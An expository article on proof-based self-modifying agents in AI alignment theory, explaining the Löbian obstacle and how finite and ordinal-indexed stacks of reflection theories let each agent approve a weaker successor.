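# Finite stacks of theories and the limit they set on self-modification

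## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot prove its own theory sound

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that can rewrite its own code or write other programs to carry on its work. Either way it produces a successor, and it first needs some reason to expect that the successor will serve the same goal without doing damage. The strictest such reason is a mathematical proof. Part of the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, considers agents that act only on what they can prove. These agents approve a successor only if they can prove that its actions will be acceptable.

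Logicians found in the 1930s that no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove that its own theorems are true. An agent that acts on proofs therefore cannot prove that a successor with the same theory will reason correctly, although it may be able to prove this of a successor with a weaker theory. The simplest remedy works within this limit by using a finite stack of theories. Each generation uses up one level, so every line of successors ends.

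### The agent and its rule of action

The standard model comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit. They call their agents "tiling" because each one approves the construction of another much like itself, forming a repeating pattern.

The agent has a goal, G, and a theory, T, in which it looks for proofs. The default outcome is whatever happens if the agent does nothing, and it is assumed to be harmless. An act is safe if it leads either to G or to the default outcome. The agent does an act only if T proves that the act is safe. For example, a program that controls the heating in a greenhouse might have the goal that no plant freezes before spring. It may open a valve only if it finds a proof that doing so either keeps the plants from freezing or changes nothing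 of importance.

Few practical systems could work this way, since most decisions involve uncertainty that no proof removes. MIRI's technical research agenda acknowledges this but defends the model as a starting point, arguing that people already use formal logic where they want extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software. Building a more capable successor seems to call for the same reliability.

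Building a successor is an act, so the rule requires the parent to prove that building it leads to G or to the default. If the parent could do this by working out everything the successor would do in every situation and proving each act safe, it would already know all of the successor's choices. MIRI points out that the successor would then be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

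Chess programs show that people can be confident in a program without being able to predict its actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves. According to the article *Vingean reflection*, they reasoned about how it searched through possible games and came to a well-founded belief that it was playing to win. In the theory of tiling agents, this becomes a rule that the parent's proofs may cover every action of the successor but do not name a particular action in advance.

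Suppose, then, that the successor uses the same theory T and follows the same rule. By examining its code the parent can prove:

> For every act b, if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.

What the parent needs in order to approve the successor is slightly different:

> For every act b, if the successor does b, then b is safe.

To move from "the successor has proved this act safe" to "this act is safe", the parent needs the general principle that whenever T proves an act safe, the act is safe. This step is easy to overlook because the parent does not need the principle when it has an actual proof. It can check the proof and, since it has the same axioms, adopt the conclusion. But the parent must also trust proofs that the successor has yet to find. To do so, it would have to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor, which reasons the same way, is therefore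 sound too.

### Theories, proofs and consistency

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them by logic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which has a few axioms about zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction, by which a property that holds of 0, and that passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. A theory proves a sentence when a finite chain of steps, each of which a machine can check, leads from the axioms to that sentence. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4 in a few lines.

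A proof is a string of symbols, so a number can encode it, much as a number encodes any computer file. This lets arithmetic express facts about proofs. For example, "some number encodes a PA proof of φ" is a sentence about numbers, which we can write as Prov(φ). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes the claim that PA proves φ, which we make from outside PA, from Prov(φ), which can appear in PA's own proofs. The distinction hardly matters when φ is 2 + 2 = 4, because PA proves both φ and Prov(φ). It matters a great deal when nobody knows whether a proof of φ exists, which is the parent's situation.

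A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. PA with the extra axiom 2 + 2 = 5 is inconsistent, because PA proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent that used one could find a safety proof for any act, however harmful. The consistency statement Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

According to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a consistent theory T that contains elementary arithmetic does not prove Con(T), the sentence that expresses T's consistency. A mathematician may still be able to establish the consistency of T by a perfectly convincing argument, as is possible for many theories, but that argument cannot be carried out within T. The theorem also depends on how Con(T) is worded.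 J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial definition of "provable" under which a theory does prove a sentence that looks like its own consistency, but that definition lacks properties of ordinary provability that the proof of Gödel's theorem uses.

### Soundness, and how much of it an agent needs

An agent that acts on proofs needs its theory to be sound as well as consistent. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements about the ordinary natural numbers. PA is usually considered sound. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound: PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because, by Gödel's theorem, PA cannot refute it. Suppose an agent uses this theory and wants a program that searches for a contradiction in PA to find one and stop. The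 agent can prove that starting the program achieves this goal, so it would start the program, which would run forever.

The protection an agent gets from consistency alone depends on the logical form of the statements it relies on. Logicians sort arithmetical statements by how "for all" and "there is" alternate at the front, provided a machine can check the rest by calculation.

| Class | Pattern | Example |
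|---|---|---|
| Π1 | for all | At every step, the program's error light is off. |
| Π2 | for all, there is | On every input, the program stops at some step. |
| Π3 | for all, there is, for all | For every input there is a step after which the program's output never changes. |

A false Π1 statement has a counterexample, which T can confirm by calculation. If T proved a false Π1 statement, it would therefore also prove the negation, so a consistent theory proves only true Π1 statements. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives a formal counterpart, showing that even a very weak arithmetic can prove that Con(T), itself a Π1 statement, is equivalent to the soundness of T for universal statements of a simple kind. Consistency does not guarantee that a theory's Π2 theorems are true. For example, the false theorem "the search stops at some step" is Π2 (with an unused "for all" in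 front), and no calculation refutes it, because at every step the search might still stop later. A parent whose goal is that something never happens could therefore rely on a successor whose theory is consistent, while a parent whose goal is that something eventually happens needs the successor's theory to meet a stronger soundness condition. If the successor uses the parent's own theory, then by Gödel's theorem the parent cannot prove even that the theory is consistent.

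To state full soundness, one would like a single sentence: everything that T proves is true. The language of arithmetic has no room for it. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Logicians therefore use a schema, which is a pattern that yields one axiom for each formula φ(x):

> For every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If φ(x) is "x is the sum of four squares", the axiom is that for every number x, if T proves that x is the sum of four squares, then x is the sum of four squares. Axioms of this form make up the soundness schema for T, which logicians call uniform reflection. A weaker version, local reflection, covers only single sentences without a variable. The parent needs the version with a variable, because if the possible acts are numbered and φ(x) is "act number x is safe", the axiom is the principle that was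 missing from the parent's argument.

### Why the schema cannot come from within

Suppose that T, a theory containing elementary arithmetic, proves its own soundness schema. Three lines are enough to bring it down:

1. Take 0 = 1 for φ. Then T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
2. T also proves that 0 is not equal to 1, so T proves "T does not prove 0 = 1".
3. That sentence is Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem a theory that proves its own consistency statement is inconsistent.

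Adding the schema as an axiom does not help if the schema is meant to cover the enlarged theory, because the same three lines then apply to that theory.

Halbach gives a version of the argument that does not need Gödel's second theorem. It uses a sentence γ that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove γ"; Gödel showed how to construct such sentences. If T proves γ, then γ is false by the equivalence and true by the schema. T can carry out both inferences, so it proves that it does not prove γ. By the equivalence, T therefore proves γ. But then T also proves that it proves γ, so it has proved a contradiction.

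Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, largely rules out having T prove only the harmless instances of the schema. For any sentence φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that in PA the implication is provable only in the trivial case where φ is provable anyway. Levine observes that Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

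The parent can therefore prove "if my successor proves act 17 safe, then act 17 is safe" only if it can prove act 17 safe without the successor's help. The general principle, which covers all acts at once, has a worse consequence. Suppose T proved that every act it proves safe is safe. If T also proved the single sentence "all acts are safe", it would prove each act safe, and by the principle each act would be safe. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T would prove "if T proves that all acts are safe, then all acts are safe". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that all acts are safe, including disastrous ones, and the agent's rule of action would no longer exclude anything. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites it as the serious difficulty that research on proof-based agents met.

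### Stronger theories and the counting of levels

None of this is a reason to doubt that PA is sound, but a proof of its soundness has to use something PA lacks. The standard set theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel (ZF), can collect all the natural numbers into one infinite set and define what it means for an arithmetical sentence to be true of them. The proof is then routine. The axioms of PA are true and each rule of logic preserves truth, so by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true. PA cannot carry out this proof because, by Tarski's theorem, it cannot define truth for arithmetical sentences.

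Adding less than set theory to PA is also enough to prove PA sound. It suffices to add a new predicate for "true", suitable axioms for that predicate, and induction for formulas that contain it. Halbach does not know how to obtain the soundness schema without some such addition. Many philosophers hold that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to its soundness, which would make the parent's problem seem like a technicality. Halbach suspects that this commitment is an illusion, and that people use a notion of truth to piece together an informal soundness proof and then forget that they used one.

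An agent that reasons in ZF can vouch for the proofs of a successor that reasons in PA, but not for those of a successor that also reasons in ZF. Adding the soundness schema for any sound theory T to T's axioms gives a stronger theory that proves T sound but cannot prove itself sound. Repeating this step builds the stack. An agent with five such levels below its own theory can hand down a weaker theory five times. A stack may also have infinitely many levels, in which case finite numbers are not enough to label them.

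Ordinals continue the labelling. They begin with the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. After all of these comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2. Every ordinal has a next one. Going down is different, since ω has no immediate predecessor: below it there are only finite numbers, and none of them is the last. Logicians call ω and ω·2 limit ordinals for this reason. (Much larger ordinals also serve as a measure of how strong a theory is.)

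Every descent through the ordinals is finite. For example, the first step down from ω·2 must land on a finite number or on ω+n for some finite n. If it lands on ω+3, the descent can take at most three more steps before the next one must land on a finite number, perhaps 5 or perhaps a billion. From there, it can take at most that many steps to reach 0. Nobody can say in advance how long a descent from ω·2 will be, because its length depends on two free choices, where the first step lands and which finite number comes later.

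## A finite stack of theories, one level used per generation

The simplest stacks are finite and need only whole numbers as labels. T(0) is the base theory, and each later theory, T(n+1), consists of the axioms of T(n) plus the soundness schema for T(n). T(5) therefore contains the soundness schemas for all five theories below it. If the base theory is PA, then T(1) is PA plus the axioms that whatever PA proves of a number is true of it. T(2) adds the same kind of axiom about T(1), which covers proofs that use T(1)'s new axioms.

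If the base theory is sound, every level is sound. Suppose that every theorem of T(n) is true. Then whenever T(n) proves φ(x) for some number x, φ(x) is true, so the axioms that T(n+1) adds are true. True axioms yield only true theorems, so T(n+1) is sound. By induction from T(0), every level of finite height is sound. We make this argument from outside the stack and assume that the base is sound.

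A consistent base theory is not enough to keep the theories above it consistent. Halbach's example of a consistent but unsound theory is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". The soundness schema for this theory implies that the theory is consistent, and therefore that PA, which is part of it, is consistent too. That contradicts the extra axiom, so T(1) is inconsistent.

### How a parent approves its successor

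Suppose a parent that works in T(n+1) is considering whether to build a successor that works in T(n). Each follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule of doing only what its own theory proves safe. The parent's proof has five lines, each a theorem of T(n+1).

1. For every act b, if the successor does b, then T(n) proves that b is safe. The parent establishes this by reading the successor's code, which performs an act only after finding such a proof.
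2. For every act b, if T(n) proves that b is safe, then b is safe. This is the soundness schema for T(n), with "act number x is safe" as the formula φ(x). No other line of the proof needs the extra level.
3. For every act b, if the successor does b, then b is safe. This follows by ordinary logic.
4. If the successor does nothing, the default outcome follows. The parent has to check this separately, because a successor that finds no proofs will stay idle.
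5. Building the successor leads to G or to the default outcome, whether the successor acts or stays idle.

The proof shows that building the successor is safe, as the parent's rule requires, so the parent may build it. If the successor also worked in T(n+1), the proof would fail at line 2, which would require T(n+1) to prove its own soundness schema.

The successor can later approve a successor of its own using the same five lines, with every n lowered by one. The rule of action and the meaning of "safe" stay the same from one generation to the next, and only the theory in which the agent looks for proofs gets weaker.

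A small task, based on an example in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, shows how this works over three generations. A machine has two registers that can each hold a whole number. Writing two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12 scores 20 points, writing any other pair loses 1,000, and leaving the registers empty scores 0. The goal is a score of 20 and the default is 0, so an act is safe if it leads to either score. The grandparent works in T(2), the parent in T(1) and the child in T(0), which here is PA.

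The child tries pairs of numbers until it reaches 2 and 6, and PA proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. The child then uses these facts and a description of the machine to prove that writing 2 and 6 earns 20 points, and it writes them.

Before anyone had solved the puzzle, the parent had to decide whether to build the child. It could see from the child's code that the child would write a pair only after proving in PA that doing so was safe. By the soundness schema for PA, any such pair really would be safe. If the child found no pair, it would leave the registers empty and score 0. Neither outcome would lose 1,000 points, so T(1) proves that building the child is safe.

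The grandparent had even less information when it built the parent. The parent might write to the registers itself, build a child, or build a different program. The grandparent did not have to list these possibilities, because the parent's code showed that any action it took would come with a safety proof in T(1), and T(2) contains the soundness schema for T(1). The grandparent's proof mentions neither the child nor the numbers 2 and 6. T(1) alone would not have been enough for the grandparent. The parent's approval of the child is itself a T(1) proof that relies on the soundness of PA, so trusting the parent's approvals requires trusting T(1) as well as PA.

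### A checker and an untrusted suggester

Finding proofs is much harder than checking them, and the part of an agent that finds them may be a complicated program that nobody fully trusts. For this reason, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) divides the agent into two parts. A suggester proposes an action together with a proof, and a checker tests the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows a fallback policy, which may be as simple as doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares relate this design to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester looks for something beneficial, while the checker and the fallback keep the agent from doing worse than it would have done without a suggestion.

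The proof has to establish this inequality:

> EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

Here o is what the agent has observed, a is the proposed action, and EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory for the suggester's proofs to use, and never has to calculate its value. A bad suggester can make the agent miss opportunities, but it cannot make the agent do worse, in expectation, than the fallback as long as the theory is sound.

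Replacing its own code is an action like any other for this agent, so it needs a proof that the replacement does at least as well as the fallback. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, lists what the parent must be able to prove about a successor of the same kind:

- The successor either follows its own fallback or takes an action that its own theory proves to be at least as good.
- The successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's.
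- The successor's theory is sound.
- The parent's action really does install the successor.

The approval proof is then a chain of comparisons:

> value of installing the successor = value of what the successor will choose ≥ value of the successor's fallback ≥ value of the parent's fallback

The equality holds because the action installs the successor. For the middle comparison, the parent considers every observation the successor might make. In each case the successor either follows its fallback, which makes the two values equal, or has a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. The soundness schema lets the parent conclude from the existence of this proof that the action really is at least as good. Averaging over the possible observations gives the full middle comparison, and what the parent knows about the two fallbacks completes the chain.

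This version handles some of the uncertainty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest model leaves out. Soares shows that the parent can allow for the chance that cosmic rays, hardware failures or other agents prevent the installation. The parent must prove that attempting the installation is at least as good as its own fallback, counting the chance of failure and assuming that the successor, if installed, merely follows its fallback. The successor can have a different internal design from the parent, provided that it meets the conditions on the list.

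Fallenstein and Soares's worked example uses ZFC, the set theory ZF with the axiom of choice, as the base. The agent starts in T(7) and approves a version of itself that uses T(6), which later approves a version that uses T(5). After seven rewrites the agent works in ZFC and can no longer use this argument. Fallenstein and Soares found the result unsatisfactory as a solution but thought it might point the way to a better one.

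If the bottom level is ZFC, proving the levels consistent requires an assumption beyond ZFC, because ZFC cannot prove even its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by applying the operations of ZFC to smaller sets. The sets built up below that size form a universe in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. This universe contains the ordinary natural numbers, so a ZFC proof in it is an ordinary ZFC proof, and the conclusion of any such proof holds there. The axioms of T(1) therefore hold there too, and by the same reasoning so do the axioms of every other level. A theory whose axioms all hold in some universe cannot contain a contradiction, so every level is consistent. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to prove ZFC alone consistent, so adding any finite number of levels requires no further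 assumption.

### What the budget counts

An agent's budget is the number of further generations that can be approved using its remaining levels. It limits how deep a line of successors can go, but not how many successors an agent can build. An agent that works in T(5) can build a million successors that work in T(4), and the same soundness schema covers them all. The parent still works in T(5) afterwards. If every agent built ten successors, each one level down, the agent in T(5) would have 111,110 descendants, none more than five generations away. The budget therefore matters most to an agent that replaces itself, because each replacement moves the agent in charge one level down. An agent that stays in charge can keep building helpers indefinitely.

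The parent uses a level only when its approval rests on the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. It does not need this principle if it can check the successor's acts directly. In the register example, PA is enough to approve a program that writes 2 and 6 and then stops. Yudkowsky made the same point in the discussion of Fallenstein's early post on the problem, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), where he said that a parent that knows exactly what its successor will do in every relevant situation can trust it without running into Löb's theorem.

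Direct checking soon becomes impractical, however. A successor with 100 on-off sensors can receive about 10^30 combinations of readings, and the parent would have to check its response to each. Yudkowsky concluded that a parent can generally check a successor case by case only if the successor is far smaller than the parent. The alternative is general reasoning about the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls agents that use formal proofs the best model of such reasoning then available.

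An agent can also run out of levels without ever improving its code. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, each action also determines which program runs at the next step, so an agent that leaves its code unchanged is choosing an identical successor. If it justifies its present action by arguing that this successor will choose well, it relies on proofs in its own theory that it has not yet found, and it has no axiom that allows this. It would have to move down a level instead. An agent that justified every action this way would use up seven levels in seven steps.

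The agent can still act when the levels have run out. Fallenstein's post illustrates this with a game. A host shows the player a program, and the player can either take the current score and stop, or double the score and let the program make the next decision. A program may self-destruct, which loses everything, so the player should accept only programs that will never self-destruct and will never hand control to one that does. Fallenstein defines a series of players, AI(0), AI(1), AI(2) and so on. AI(n) searches a vast but finite list of theorems of the n-th theory above PA, doubles if it finds a theorem that the offered program is safe, and otherwise takes the score.

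AI(7) accepts AI(6) but does not accept a copy of itself. If the host offers the players in descending order, control passes from AI(7) to AI(0) and the score doubles seven times, to 128 times its starting value. AI(0) cannot accept another player like itself, so it takes the score. If the host instead offered it a program that only takes the score, PA could prove that program safe, and AI(0) would accept it, doubling the score once more before the game ended. Similarly, an agent at the bottom of a stack can do anything that the base theory proves safe, including building programs whose behaviour it can check. If the base is ZFC, the agent can approve a successor that reasons in PA, although this is a much larger drop than one level of the stack.

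### The case for a very tall stack

Seven levels is a small budget, but nothing in the construction favours the number seven. A single short program can list the axioms of T(n) for any n that it receives as input. An agent's code therefore needs to contain only that program and the number n. In decimal notation, 10^100 takes 101 digits, and in general a stack of height N takes about log N symbols to write down. The successor's code contains the number N − 1 in place of N, and the approval proof has the same few lines at every height. (Textbooks of logic often write 3 as S(S(S(0))), the third number after zero. Nobody could write out 10^100 in that notation, but a formal theory can use binary or decimal notation instead.)

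A stack of 10^100 levels would outlast any practical use. An agent that had rewritten itself a billion times a second for the age of the universe, about 14 billion years, would have used fewer than 10^27 of those levels.

The theories in the stack also use the ordinary rules of proof, and anyone who believes the base theory is sound has reason to accept the axioms they add. The stack does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because each agent trusts only theories weaker than its own.

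Proof has a further advantage when there are many generations. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that self-modification should not bring a new, independent chance of disaster each time. If tests could show that each rewrite was safe with 99.9 per cent probability, and the remaining risks were independent, the chance that nothing had gone wrong would be about 37 per cent after 1,000 rewrites and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. Proofs from true axioms do not accumulate risk in this way. If the base theory is sound, all 10^100 levels are sound, so a long line of approvals depends on the same mathematical assumption as a single one. The agent's assumptions about its hardware and surroundings may still be false, and a taller stack does not correct them.

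Because the levels run out, the stack also avoids a failure that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. If an agent's only goal were that someone press a certain button, no matter when, and it fully trusted its own future reasoning, it could argue, "If I leave the button alone now, then at the next step I will either press it or have a proof that it will still get pressed. Either way it gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." The same argument would work at every later step, so the agent would never press the button. In a stack, each delay justified this way uses up a level. An agent that starts in T(7), with pressing the button as its fallback, can delay at most seven times. At the eighth step it works in T(0), cannot use the argument, and presses the button. An agent that starts with 10^100 levels will also press the button eventually, but it could delay 10^100 times,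 so its goal would need to include a deadline or a penalty for delay.

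## Ordinal heights and how long a line of successors can be

The designer of a finite stack has to fix its height, however large, before the first agent starts work. With infinite ordinals as levels, the designer can let a later agent choose the number. Every line of successors still ends, and ordinals add another limit because an agent can use only levels that it can write down.

### Levels above all the finite ones

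From here on, T(n) is written T+n, so that the name also shows the base theory. For example, PA+5 is five levels above PA. The first infinite level, T+ω, has the axioms of T together with the soundness schemas for T+0, T+1, T+2 and so on. A single program can list all these axioms. Each proof uses only finitely many of them, so every theorem of T+ω is a theorem of some T+n.

The next theory, T+(ω+1), adds the soundness schema for T+ω. The general rule, which Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, state with more care, covers every case at once:

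> T+α consists of the axioms of T plus the soundness schema for T+β, for every β below α.

If the base theory T is sound, so are the infinite levels. Suppose some level were unsound. Then there would be a lowest unsound level, α, because every nonempty collection of ordinals has a lowest member, a property called well-ordering. The axioms that T+α adds to T concern only levels below α, which are all sound, so those axioms are true. T+α is therefore sound, which contradicts the choice of α.

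### Why every line still ends

An agent at level α can use its levels to approve a successor at level β only if β is lower than α. When β is lower, T+α contains the soundness schema for T+β, and the five-line approval proof works as it does in a finite stack. When β is equal to or higher than α, T+β includes all the axioms of T+α. A proof that T+β is sound would also show that T+α is sound, which T+α cannot prove if it is consistent.

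No line of successors goes on for ever. Suppose one did, with agents at levels α₀, α₁, α₂ and so on, each lower than the one before. Because the ordinals are well-ordered, the set of these levels would have a lowest member. But the agent at that level also builds a successor, whose level is lower still and belongs to the same set, which is a contradiction.

An agent at ω must place its first successor at some finite level n, after which n more generations can follow, for n+1 in all. The stack doesn't limit n, so the proof gives no bound on the number of generations.

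The agent at ω has to name a particular level. To approve a successor that first reads a number k from a sensor and then works in T+k, it would need to know that all the finite levels are sound. T+ω proves this for each finite level separately, but not for all of them in one statement. If it did, it would prove itself sound, because it can also prove that every proof in T+ω is a proof in some finite level. An agent at ω+1 has the missing axiom and can approve this successor.

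Higher starting levels allow more of these choices. Here is the longest kind of line from ω·2+3, in which each agent goes down as little as it can except where it has to choose a number:

| Generations | Levels of the new agents |
|---|---|
| 3 | ω·2+2, ω·2+1, ω·2 |
| 1 | ω+a, where the agent at ω·2 chooses a |
| a | one level lower each time, ending at ω |
| 1 | b, where the agent at ω chooses b |
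| b | one level lower each time, ending at 0 |

The line has 5+a+b generations, or 1,000,055 if a is 50 and b is a million. The agent that chooses b comes a+1 generations after the one that chooses a, so it may know much more about how many further rewrites the work requires. If the line starts at ω² instead, the first agent must place its successor at some level ω·k+m, and its choice of k sets how many later agents will get to make such a choice.

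### How long a line is when a counter limits the choices

Allowing a free choice of any finite number is a generous assumption. Schmitz (2014), in *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination*, considers the same problem for computer programs. One can prove that a program stops by assigning an ordinal to each of its states and showing that the ordinal decreases at every step. This alone doesn't show how soon the program stops, because a single step down from ω can land on any finite number. But the numbers in an ordinary program grow at a limited rate, which restricts where that step can land and gives a bound on the running time.

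The same idea applies to a line of successors. Suppose a counter starts at n and rises by one whenever a successor is exactly one level below its parent. At a limit ordinal, the agent chooses a number k no greater than the counter, and the counter doesn't change. The agent may move from ω to k, from ω·2 to ω+k, and from ω² to ω·k. The line is longest if every agent chooses the largest number allowed.

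Logicians have a family of functions, the Hardy functions, that give the counter's final reading when a line of this kind reaches level 0. Their definition follows the descent:

> H₀(n) = n
>
> H₍α+1₎(n) = H_α(n+1)
>
> H_λ(n) = H_λ[n](n), if λ is a limit ordinal

Here λ[n] is the level an agent moves to from λ when the counter is n. For example, ω[n] is n, (ω·2)[n] is ω+n, and ω²[n] is ω·n.

From ω, the agent moves to level n, and n one-level steps then raise the counter from n to 2n. From ω·2, the line moves to ω+n and reaches ω with the counter at 2n. The descent from ω doubles it again to 4n. From ω², the line moves to ω·n, which gives n doublings and a final counter value of n·2ⁿ. The number of one-level steps is the final counter value minus n, which excludes the steps from limits.

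| Start | Final reading | Final reading for n = 10 | One-level steps | Steps from limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 2n | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| ω·2 | 4n | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| ω² | n·2ⁿ | 10,240 | 10,230 | 11 |

Authors differ over the details of the convention. Schmitz lets the counter rise at every step, including steps from limits, and allows any new level whose written form contains no number above the counter. The Hardy values then become 2n+1, 4n+3 and 2ⁿ⁺¹(n+1)−1. Subtracting n gives the exact number of generations, which for n = 10 is 11, 33 and 22,517. He proves that no line obeying the rule can be longer, for starting levels below an ordinal called ε₀ and provided that n is at least as large as every number in the starting level's written form. (ε₀ is the first ordinal above all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and is the first of the ε-numbers, which also serve to measure the strength of theories.)

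Limiting the counter to a rise of one per generation is strict, since an agent with one more binary digit of memory than its parent can write a number about twice as large. One of Schmitz's example programs shows what happens when the counter doubles at every step. In terms of agents, the line starts at ω·3+3 with the counter at 1. Three generations later it is at ω·3 and the counter is at 8, so the next agent can be at ω·2+8. When the line reaches ω·2, the counter is at 4,096, so the next agent can be at ω+4,096. When it reaches ω, the counter is at 2^4109, a number with 1,237 digits, so the next agent can be at level 2^4109 and the line still has that many levels to descend.

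Higher starting levels give much faster growth, even if the counter rises by only one at a time. From ω³ the counter's final reading eventually exceeds any tower of exponentials of fixed height, and from ω^ω it outgrows every function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. These growth rates depend on both the ordinal and the level an agent moves to from each limit. For ε₀, according to *Fundamental sequences and fast-growing hierarchies for the Bachmann-Howard ordinal* (2022), the Hardy functions have a definite meaning only after one chooses a natural system of notation and the steps to take from each limit.

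### Which ordinals an agent can use

An agent's code has to contain its level, and a program must be able to list the axioms of the agent's theory. The agent therefore needs a notation, which consists of a finite expression for each ordinal and a program that determines which of two expressions is lower. For ordinals below ω², a pair of whole numbers is enough. For example, (2, 3) stands for ω·2+3, and the program compares the first numbers, then the second if the first are equal. Sums of powers of ω, such as ω^(ω+1)·3 + ω²·5 + 7, cover everything below ε₀, and logicians have devised notations that go much further.

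These heights cannot include every ordinal. An ordinal is computable if some program can arrange whole numbers in an order of that length. For example, a program that puts all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives an order of length ω·2. Each program describes at most one order, and one can number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the ordinals extend far beyond any such numbering. Some ordinals therefore lie above all the computable ones, and no agent of this kind can start at those heights.

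No program lists exactly the valid notations, so the designer cannot give an agent a list in which it could always look up a higher one. If there were such a program, a second program could place all the listed orders end to end and add one more element at the top. The result would be a computable well-ordering longer than every computable well-ordering, including itself, which is impossible. Recognizing valid notations is even harder than this argument suggests. As Pakhomov and colleagues recall, the set of programs that produce well-orderings is complete for Π¹₁, a class of statements about all possible sets of numbers, so even a complete list of the truths of arithmetic would not be enough to compute it.

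The ordering that a notation describes may look well-behaved and yet contain an infinite descent. The proof that every line ends then no longer applies, and the theories may also be false. Pakhomov and colleagues show that if a stack is built on PA along any computable ordering that PA proves to be linear, each theory in the stack proves induction along every lower part of the ordering. If a lower part contains an infinite descent that a formula of arithmetic can describe, induction along that part is false, so the theory is unsound. An agent that guessed at a higher notation could end up with a theory in which it finds safety proofs for harmful acts.

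Even among valid notations, two notations for the same ordinal can give different theories. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, points out that for stacks that add consistency statements, this difficulty begins at ω+1. T+ω is a definite set of axioms, but a sentence of arithmetic can refer to it only through a program that lists them. Two programs may list the same axioms although T+ω cannot prove that they do, and the soundness schemas written with these programs may then differ in strength. For a related soundness principle, Walsh (2022), in *A Robust Proof-Theoretic Well-Ordering*, reports that every computable ordinal has two notations that yield theories whose soundness statements are not provably equivalent over a standard base theory.

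The choice of notation matters when an agent approves a successor. A parent at ω+1 trusts T+ω as its own notation describes it. If the successor lists the axioms with a different program, the parent must first prove that the two lists agree, and it may be unable to. In *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018), a notation has four parts: a formula for which numbers belong to the ordering, a formula for which of two numbers comes first, a proof that the ordering is linear, and the number that marks the place in it. Two notations are comparable only if they share the first three parts. A line of successors would therefore do best to use one notation system from the start. Logicians agree in practice on which systems are natural, but Walsh finds no convincing precise definition of "natural".

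### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

Alan Turing was the first to study such stacks, in his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939). He was studying the incompleteness that Gödel had found, not successors, and wanted to know how much of it one could overcome by repeatedly adding consistency statements, or local reflection, through the computable ordinals. His main result was that for every true Π1 statement, there is a notation for ω+1 such that the theory at that level, starting from PA, proves the statement.

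A simplified version of Turing's method shows how this is possible. Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved at the time, is a Π1 statement. A program can list the axioms of T+ω and test another possible counterexample to Fermat's theorem before it writes each one. If it ever finds a counterexample, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. Since there is no counterexample, the program lists exactly the axioms of T+ω. The next level asserts that the theory on this list is consistent. This implies that the program never adds 0 = 1, so it never finds a counterexample, and Fermat's theorem is true. In Turing's own system, this trick first becomes possible at ω. Each finite ordinal has only one notation, but a notation for ω contains a program that runs through the finite levels, and infinitely many programs do that.

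The consistency statement adds nothing to anyone's knowledge of Fermat's theorem here, because one must already know that there is no counterexample to know that the peculiar program lists the right axioms. Turing called the completeness theorem "of no value" for this reason, in a passage that Walsh quotes. He had also hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the ordinal needed to prove it, but any true Π1 statement can be proved at ω+1 or lower if one may choose the notation freely.

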